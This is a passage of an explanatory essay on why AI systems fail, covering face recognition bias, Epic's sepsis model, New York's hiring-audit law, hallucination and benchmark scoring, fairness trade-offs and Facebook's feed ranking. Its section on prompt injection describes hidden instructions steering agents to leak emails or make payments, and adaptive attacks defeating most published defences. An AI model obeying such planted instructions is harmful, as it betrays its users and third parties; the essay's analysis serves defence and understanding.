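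The effect of a high ratio depends on how an organisation uses the software. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), the scientist who presents NIST's results, imagines a casino that compares its 10,000 daily visitors with photographs of 500 known cheats. If the software matches two different people once in a million comparisons, each visitor has about a 500 × 0.000001 = 0.0005 chance of a false alarm, and the casino gets about five false alarms a day. If the visitors and the cheats all came from a group with a false match rate 23 times higher, it would get about 115. The same ratio matters much less for unlocking a phone, which involves only one comparison.

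In June 2026 Grother still reported differences in false match rates for most of the algorithms that developers submit. With one algorithm, about one search in 16 for an East Asian woman returned the wrong person, compared with roughly one in 1,300 for an Eastern European man.

The Federation of American Scientists found that among developers that submitted several versions between 2018 and 2026, some greatly reduced the gaps, while for others the gaps stayed the same or grew. The improvements suggest that better design can help. NIST publishes every developer's results by name, so the developers that didn't improve knew about their gaps too. Many buyers may look mainly at overall accuracy, where a product can rank near the top despite large gaps. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that gaps are narrowing in the newest software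 for estimating age, which NIST tests separately.

NIST's testing of facial recognition is voluntary, and some companies don't take part. The tests also use much better photographs than the police often have. No large collection of surveillance images is labeled with both the identity and the demographic group of the people shown, so nobody can measure differences in accuracy between groups well in the setting where errors do the most damage. By March 2026, at least nine people in the United States were known to have been wrongly arrested after a false match, and most of them were Black.

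### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to a large share of American hospitals, sold them a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. The company built the model from about 405,000 patient records that three health systems collected between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although Epic had published very little about how well it worked.

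In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital was an Epic customer, published their own test of the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. Its main measure was the chance that the model scores a patient who develops sepsis higher than one who does not. Random scores would give 0.5. Epic claimed between 0.76 and 0.83 in its documents, but the researchers found 0.63.

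They also calculated that, with the alarm set at a score of 6, within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 hospital stays. The patient developed sepsis in 843 of those stays, or 12 per cent. The model would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

Epic objected that a hospital has to adjust the alarm threshold to its own patients before using the model, and said that customers could see the full formula. But changing the threshold only trades missed patients against false alarms, and cannot raise the model's AUC of 0.63. Seeing the formula would not have revealed the problem, because the Michigan team also needed the hospital's records of who became ill and when.

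The disagreement was partly about which predictions should count. In a later study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), another Michigan team found that the model ranked patients correctly 87 per cent of the time when they counted scores from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62 per cent when they counted only scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have learned partly from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. A vendor could therefore honestly report a high figure for a product that rarely gave doctors new information.

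Epic changed the model in 2022, Casey Ross reported that October in the health news outlet STAT. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. These changes closely match the criticisms and came about sixteen months after the Michigan study. Local training should make the model more accurate, but it also makes a test at one hospital a weaker guide to the model's performance at another.

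Secrecy explains only part of the delay. Researchers with no connection to a customer could not test the model, but every hospital that used it had the records for a check like Michigan's. Hospital managers had bought a product that came with reassuring figures, and they could not know the figures were wrong for their patients unless they assigned staff to compare the model's scores with the hospital's records.

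### New York City's compulsory audits

Rejected job applicants are less able than a hospital to find failures, because they cannot run an employer's software and often do not know it exists. New York City tried to help them with Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must tell applicants about the tool, have an independent auditor check it every year, and post the results on their websites.

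The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and racial group. If it advances 40 per cent of male applicants and 30 per cent of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American employment lawyers traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can post a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

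For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. They found no audit for about 95 per cent of the employers, but the study explains why nobody can know whether all of these employers were breaking the law.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law could therefore cover one employer and not another that uses identical software, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their use of a tool, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge the decision. An employer that has posted no audit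 might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might have an audit that it prefers not to publish. The study's term for this uncertainty is *null compliance*.

Employers also have a financial reason to post nothing. The study puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit could give the plaintiffs evidence. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because employers with poor results kept them private or because the tools were mostly fair, and the posted audits cannot show which.

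The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. This is a poor way to find violations when people don't know that software has scored them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that he called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints.

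The comptroller's staff also looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to a summary of the review on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025). More diligent officials could evidently have found more. But the 17 were only possible violations, and better enforcement will not settle who is covered while employers decide that themselves.

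### What an auditor needs

An auditor must be able to run the system on chosen inputs, which computer scientists call query access. Developers control this access unless they sell the product openly, as the face-analysis companies did. Employers covered by Local Law 144 often rent their tools from vendors, and *Null Compliance* notes that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the vendor's software or training data. The city placed the law's duties on employers because it has no power over vendors based elsewhere.

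Even an auditor who can query a model will find only the failures they think to test for. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors should also be able to examine the model's internal workings and the documents on how its developer built it, so that they can search for weaknesses systematically. Developers worry about trade secrets, but the paper points out that auditors could work on the company's premises, as auditors in other industries do.

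Outcome data, or records of what happened to people, are often harder to get than the software. Buolamwini and Gebru could collect their own because the sex of a member of parliament is public knowledge. In other cases, such as the hospital algorithm, the deployer has the data.

| System | Who can run it? | Who has the outcome data? |
|---|---|---|
| Face-analysis services in 2017 | Anyone with an account | Anyone who collects labelled photographs |
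| Face recognition software in NIST's tests | NIST, if the developer submits it | NIST, from government photographs |
| Epic's sepsis model | Epic and its customers | The hospitals |
| Hiring tools | The vendor, and the employer in part | The employer, but only for people it hired |
| Social media ranking | The platform | The platform, in part |

Even with full access to a hiring tool, an auditor can measure whether it rejects one group more often than another, but not whether it rejects good workers. An employer can compare the tool's scores with the later performance of the people it hired, but nobody knows how well the rejected applicants would have done. To find out, the employer would have to hire some low-scoring applicants and see how they perform.

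Auditors also need protection from lawsuits. The terms of many online services forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, which are the usual methods for testing a website for discrimination. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that academics who broke such terms for this purpose would not be committing a crime under America's main computer-hacking law. Companies can still sue for breach of contract or close a researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of academics at New York University who were studying its political advertisements with data from volunteers. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports on hate speech on the platform. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but a small organisation can run out of money before it wins such a case.

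Owners could remove much of this risk by promising not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose this in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* and compare it with the protection many software companies already give people who report security flaws. A legislature could grant similar protection without waiting for companies to agree.

### Researchers' access to platform data in Europe

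The European Union has gone further than New York by giving outsiders a legal right to data. The strictest rules in its Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. One of these rules lets qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit organisations, study data that are already public on a platform, such as posts and their view counts.

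Another rule covers data that only the company holds, which could include results from experiments on its ranking system. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and are studying a risk that the act recognises, such as harm to minors or to elections. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for a change if it does not have the data or if disclosure would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but the regulator decides whether to make it.

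This second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect, so in 2026 it is still too new to judge. The public-data rule is older, and companies have resisted it. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access so burdensome that researchers often got incomplete or unreliable data. In December it fined X €120m, in part because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves and its procedures obstructed those who applied for access.

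In 2026, researchers have a legal right to ask for internal data from the largest online services only. A regulator can order those services to provide the data, but there is some evidence that companies will be slow to cooperate. The right would not help anyone test a sepsis model, and someone studying hiring tools could use it only if the tool were part of one of those services.

### How easy detection is

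The engineering view is right that failures can be easy to detect for someone with access to the system and a record of the correct answers. Two researchers with 1,270 photographs found failures in the products of three large companies. Rare errors require larger tests, which a government agency can pay for. A system that wrongly matches one pair of faces in 15,000 would probably pass a test of 1,000 pairs, so NIST uses more than a billion.

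Without access, outsiders may be able to show that something is suspicious, but seldom what is wrong or how many people it affects. Students with full use of the internet could not tell whether 373 employers had broken New York's law or had nothing to disclose. The owner nearly always has better access than any outsider, so if a failure stays hidden for years, the owner most likely didn't look or didn't publish what it found. Testing was not technically difficult for Epic, but the company did not have to publish an independent test before selling its model, and hospitals bought it anyway.

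## Failures with no known complete fix

Microsoft soon removed most of the errors that auditors had found in its face-analysis software. Other failures have been publicly known for years, and companies have reduced them but not eliminated them. Supporters of the hard-problem view think these failures persist because nobody knows how to fix them completely.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) gives a general reason to expect such failures. When ordinary software has a bug, a programmer can usually find the faulty instruction and rewrite it. A machine-learning model's behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, and it is hard to trace a mistake to any few of them. Developers test the model on particular cases, which give only limited evidence of how it will behave in others. Hendrycks and colleagues write that such systems "cannot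 become error-free with short code patches". They also warn that competition may push companies into taking shortcuts on safety, so someone can accept that these failures are hard to fix and still think commercial incentives contribute to them.

### False statements by language models

A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It sometimes states plausible falsehoods as confidently as facts, which researchers call hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked one model for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

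They trace the problem to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit a model to an enormous body of text. Their argument compares producing true statements with recognising them. Anyone can turn a language model into a checker by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a high enough probability. If this checker makes many mistakes, the model will also produce many falsehoods. In simplified notation, they prove that

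error rate ≥ 2 × checker's error rate − V/E − δ

V/E, the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible false ones, is small for birthdays because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training text, and pretraining tends to make it small. If the training text never mentions the birthdays of a group of people, a checker can do no better than chance on them. Its error rate is then about one half, so the model's error rate on those birthdays must be close to 100 per cent.

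A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the number of unseen facts from the facts that appear exactly once. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 recorded sightings are of species she has seen only once, she should expect about 20 per cent of her next sightings to be of species new to her list. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model will probably get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the text repeats it many times.

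These proofs describe an idealised setting. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, points out that in an earlier version of the argument, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a "fact" is a statement that belongs to the source of the training documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes the training text contains only valid ones. The theory explains well why rare facts lead to errors, but it cannot predict how often a particular chatbot will mislead people.

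Engineers have already fixed some hallucinations that have a different cause. In ten trials, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Language models process text in chunks that may contain several letters, so they are badly suited to counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through a problem in writing before answering, spells out the word and reliably counts correctly.

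Kalai and colleagues also deny that hallucination is inevitable after pretraining. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but few people would want it as a chatbot. It is harder to build a model that answers a wide range of questions and declines only those it would get wrong.

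### Tests that reward guessing

Developers continue training models after pretraining, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this effort. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of guessing a birthday correctly. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing scores 0.2 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores (0.2 × 1) − (0.8 × 3) = −2.2 on average, and the model does better by saying "I don't know".

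| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −2.2 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L* ÷ (1 + *L*), which is 75 per cent when *L* is 3.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, shows how accuracy scores can obscure large differences in error rates. On a set of factual questions, the company's o4-mini model got 24 per cent right and 75 per cent wrong, and declined to answer 1 per cent. Its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined 52 per cent. A ranking by accuracy would put the older model first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

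Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested whether different scoring would favour a safer system. They gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models of late 2025. In the safer version, the model answered each question twice and declined to give a final answer if it judged that the two disagreed. This reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, but its share of wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent, judging by the published scores. The other three models also lost accuracy, so a developer that cared mainly about accuracy rankings would have had a reason to reject the safer version.

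The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question. The safer version now did better with all four models and at every penalty tested. Without the safer version, all four models scored below zero when the researchers deducted 3 or 9 points per error, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored higher. Stating the rule helps a model adjust to the stakes, but, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely state the stakes when they ask a chatbot something.

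Hallucination is therefore both a technical failure and an effect of incentives. Better scoring cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training data, and no known method identifies exactly when a model is wrong. Developers can make a model decline to answer more often, but they have a reason not to if high accuracy gets their product noticed. This incentive comes from tests, and it would affect a university laboratory that wanted a high ranking as well as a company that wanted sales. OpenAI's post calls changing the scoring a "straightforward fix" but also describes hallucination as stubbornly hard to solve fully. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and blaming tests used across the whole field is convenient for the company. A developer can train its own models to decline more often without waiting for leaderboards to change. Whether users would accept such a model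 is a commercial question, as it is for a less sycophantic one.

Error rates in 2026 suggest that developers have made a lot of progress. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, tests models on business, law, health and other subjects. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right. The lowest rate was 4 per cent, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On the original test, published in November 2025, the lowest was 28 per cent, for Claude 4.5 Haiku (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The two figures are not strictly comparable because the questions have changed, but the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

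A model can have a hallucination rate of 4 per cent and still answer far fewer than 96 per cent of questions correctly. The highest accuracy of any model on the new test was 68 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11 per cent and the best net score, 54, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These figures imply that it got about 59 per cent of the questions right and 5 per cent wrong, and left 36 per cent unanswered or only partly answered. Developers have evidently made some models much better at declining to answer, but even the best cannot answer every question and still get some wrong.

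### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Companies increasingly connect language models to web browsers, email and other software so that the models can carry out tasks for users. Developers call such a system an agent. Agents often have to read text written by strangers, who can insert instructions in the hope that the agent will follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is a separate problem from agents exceeding their permissions without an attacker's involvement. A successful attack could lead an agent to reveal someone's emails or empty a bank account, according to Fortune (2025).

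*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older weakness in websites. Its author, David C, is one of the agency's technical directors. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, a database runs text that a visitor typed into a web page as a command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

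A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and text from strangers as one sequence, with no firm boundary between instructions and information, and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the untrusted text, train the model to give it less weight or use another program to look for suspicious passages. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but they don't create that boundary. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, as they can with SQL injection.

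Experiments support his caution. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Attackers' success rates against most of these defences were originally reported as near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. Security is harder to test than crash protection because an attacker can study a new defence and change the attack, while a crash-test barrier stays the same when a manufacturer improves its car.

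OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated system that searches for ways to attack the agent so that the company can fix them before criminals find them. The company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. It was optimistic that finding and fixing weaknesses quickly would keep reducing the risk, as TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* reported. A company has little to gain from exaggerating a weakness in something it sells, so the admission is fairly good evidence that the problem is hard.

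Researchers have had more success by limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from a team at Google and ETH Zurich, describes such a system. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot take any action. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks actions that break its rules. The untrusted text may still mislead the second model, but it cannot add a step to the plan.

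This design completed 77 per cent of a standard set of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. The loss is modest, but the design struggles when a user wants an agent to read a message and follow whatever instructions it contains, because nobody can write the plan in advance.

David C favours this general approach and mentions a simple rule for applying it. A model processing someone's text should have no more power than that person would have. An agent would then be unable to make payments while reading emails from strangers. The person who proposed the rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Developers therefore know how to make a much safer agent, but not one that can safely do everything they advertise. They have to decide how much usefulness to give up, and that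 decision is commercial as well as technical.

### Definitions of fairness that conflict

Better engineering cannot remove every conflict between reasonable ideas of fairness. One example is COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those with no new offence on record within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that its score was fair because people with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race.

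Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, explained in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) why both sides could be right about the data. For any tool that flags some people as high risk,

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

The base rate, *p*, is the share of a group who will reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

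Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a true positive rate of 0.6 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (60%) | 300 | 120 |
| All people flagged (80% of them reoffend) | 375 | 150 |
| People flagged who do not reoffend | 75 | 30 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
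| False-positive rate | 75 ÷ 500 = 15% | 30 ÷ 800 = 3.75% |

The formula gives the same results, 1 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.0375 for Group B. Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B.

An engineer could equalise the false-positive rates, but the groups would then have to differ on another measure. To lower Group A's rate to 3.75 per cent with the same PPV, the tool would have to catch only 15 per cent of that group's reoffenders. Alternatively, the engineer could let Group B's rate rise to 15 per cent. If the tool still caught 60 per cent of Group B's reoffenders, it would flag 120 people who would not reoffend, instead of 30, and half of its flags in that group would be wrong.

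*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves that a risk score cannot satisfy three common fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Mullainathan's hospital study is good evidence for the engineering view, and his optimism about the hospital algorithm is consistent with this proof, because the developer had chosen a poor target and could replace it with a better one.

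This is the most secure example for the hard-problem view, because no later discovery can overturn the arithmetic. It is less clearly a failure of machine learning, since the formula also applies to a judge who sorts defendants into high and low risk. Better predictions can make the conflict much smaller. If the PPV rose to 0.95 and nothing else changed, the gap between the two groups' false-positive rates would fall from about 11 percentage points to about 2.

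The base rates may be wrong. Police records count arrests and charges rather than crimes, so a group that the police watch more closely can appear to reoffend more often. Someone still has to choose which kind of equality matters most, and a vendor may prefer the definition its product already satisfies. Commercial incentives could therefore play a part even where the mathematics is beyond dispute.

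### Google Photos and the blocked label

In June 2015 Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped the service from using the label. In January 2018 the journalist Tom Simonite reported in WIRED that searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" still found nothing, even in a collection full of animal pictures. In May 2023 Nico Grant and Kashmir Hill of The New York Times found that Google Photos still could not find gorillas, and neither could Apple's photo app. Google told them that the benefit of the label did not outweigh the risk of harm.

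Blocking the word stopped the insult at once and inconvenienced only the few people who wanted to find their pictures of gorillas, but it did not correct whatever had led the model to confuse people with animals. Google still had the block in place nearly eight years later.

One technical reason to keep such a block even after the model improves is that testing cannot rule out rare errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google tested a new version on 3 million photographs of people and found no mistakes of this kind. By a common statistical rule, it could be about 95 per cent confident that the true error rate was below 3 ÷ 3,000,000, or one in a million. If users then uploaded a billion photographs of people, the service could still make as many as 1,000 of these mistakes. The same problem applies to any very large service that cannot tolerate even a rare error.

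The incentive view explains the block just as well. Blocking the label was a cheap way to prevent further embarrassment, and Google would have gained little by restoring it. The rapid improvement in commercial face analysis after 2017 suggests that engineers can greatly reduce errors of this kind when a company wants them to. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google tried hard and failed to reach an acceptable error rate, or decided the attempt was not worth the money.

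### The decision to deploy

Supporters of the incentive view can accept that a problem is hard and still object that the company chose to release the product. Researchers had been discussing prompt injection since 2022, but OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 and wrote two months later that the weakness would probably never go away entirely. The Decoder, a technology news site, criticised OpenAI for comparing prompt injection to scams. It argued that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise scams but only OpenAI can fix its agent.

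The criticism is partly fair. OpenAI did keep working on the problem, and people reasonably use many products that are not perfectly safe. Someone who turns on an agent also benefits from it. But the user's inbox contains messages from friends, patients or clients who never agreed to the risk, and an attack could expose their secrets too. Those losses are an externality, so the company has less reason to consider them when deciding whether the agent is safe enough to release.

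How much risk is acceptable depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift. A developer that cannot eliminate hallucination can still keep its model out of uses where errors are dangerous, or require someone to check the answers. David C similarly writes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.

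What happened with SQL injection makes him fear that companies will ignore this advice. Websites came to depend on databases before most sites were protected, and attacks peaked around 2010. Programmers could prevent that weakness completely, yet safer methods became the norm only after a decade of break-ins and leaked data.

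## Repairs that would cost a company users or revenue

Some repairs reduce something a company makes money from, such as how often people open its app, so they are a good test of the view that failures result from commercial incentives. The best-documented cases are social media feeds and chatbots. Engineers can change how either behaves by adjusting a few weights, and the company can measure how each change affects usage before deciding whether to keep it.

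### How a feed scores posts

Many social media companies use engagement ranking, which orders content by the predicted chance that a user will click, comment, share or keep watching. For each post, a model estimates the chance of each action. The platform multiplies each chance by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. A simple version with three actions is

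score = (*a* × chance of a like) + (*b* × chance of a comment) + (*c* × chance of a reshare)

Engineers can check the predicted chances against what users do, but they can't check the weights this way, because the company sets them according to what it wants more of. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The code Twitter published that spring also included negative weights, so a tweet that a user was likely to report moved down the feed.

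Suppose a user could see either a friend's holiday photograph or an angry political post. The chances below are invented. A like always counts for 1 and a reshare for 5, and only the weight on comments changes.

| | Like | Comment | Reshare | Score if a comment counts 30 | Score if a comment counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photograph | 30% | 1% | 1% | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Angry political post | 10% | 3% | 2% | 1.10 | 0.35 |

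Lowering the weight of a comment from 30 to 5 moves the photograph above the angry post, with the order changing at 7.5. An engineer can make this repair in a minute, but it reduces the number of comments. If the platform shows 1,000 such users the photograph instead of the angry post, it can expect 10 comments instead of 30, and a manager with a target for comments will miss it badly.

### Facebook's change of 2018

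In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that its feed would favour posts that started conversations, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". He said research suggested that such conversations were better for people's well-being than passively watching videos. He also said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook with the change.

Much of the public evidence about the change comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to American officials and journalists in 2021. That September, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in The Wall Street Journal that Facebook's point system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. They also found a commercial motive, as Facebook's staff were worried that people had been commenting and posting less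 during 2017.

Facebook's researchers soon noticed side effects of the new ranking. A Polish political party told the company that the change had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative. The party had reasons to blame Facebook for its own tone, but Facebook's data scientists also found that false and hostile posts were unusually common among reshares.

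### Corrections that Facebook's staff proposed

Facebook's ranking boosted posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. The company had removed this boost for posts about politics and health, and its staff found that doing so reduced the spread of false information. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Zuckerberg that the company extend the change to other posts. According to her memo after the meeting, he did not want to apply it broadly, and the company would not launch it if it significantly reduced meaningful social interactions. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

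Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in The New York Times in November 2020 that Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, then trained a model to recognise the bad ones and move them down the feed. This worked, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then weakened the demotion until usage no longer fell. Facebook approved that version, which left more of the bad posts in people's feeds.

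Facebook made a third correction without reducing user activity. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in The Washington Post in October 2021 that, starting in 2017, Facebook had counted an angry emoji as five likes when ranking posts. Some employees warned early on that this would favour provocative posts, and in 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook reduced the weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence.

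The "bad for the world" model fits the incentive view almost exactly, because Facebook knew of the fault, had a working fix and chose a weaker one to protect a usage figure. The angry emoji is harder to explain by profit, because the full repair cost Facebook nothing. Managers may have overestimated the cost, or perhaps nobody had a strong reason to check it. Haugen and the journalists chose what to publish, so the documents may also include too few of the corrections that Facebook made at a loss.

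Facebook, now Meta, denied putting profit before safety. Zuckerberg called the argument that the company deliberately pushed angry content for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want to appear beside such content. He also cited the 2018 change, which the company made knowing that people would spend less time on its site. He had told investors that showing fewer viral videos had cut usage by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly two minutes for each daily user.

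His point about advertisers is a good reason to doubt that Facebook wanted anger for its own sake, but a company could still weaken a repair simply because it reduces visits. Facebook did sacrifice some of the time people spent on it in 2018, though it was also trying to revive commenting and posting, so it was partly exchanging one kind of usage for another.

### What users say they want from a feed

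A defender of engagement ranking can say that it gives people what they choose. To test this, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

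The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the tweets in the chronological feed varied. Tweets that the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed and 0.24 more hostility to the other political side. They also made readers feel 0.17 worse about that side. Participants valued the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, by 0.06, but valued its political tweets 0.18 less than those in the chronological feed. These results weakly support the defence for tweets in general but contradict it for political ones. Twitter's own tests had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, which suggests that people will spend time on political tweets they would rather not see.

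Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten tweets that each participant said they most wanted. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's feed. But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking people what they want can therefore make the remaining hostility more one-sided. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets helped. A platform with more tweets to choose from might do better, since the researchers had only about 20 per person, half of them picked by the algorithm.

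For another experiment, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) wrote a browser extension that reordered X's feed without the company's help. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers targeted posts that had at least four. The study ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American users completed it. After three days with an ordinary feed, some participants had these posts pushed down for a week and others had more of them added, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

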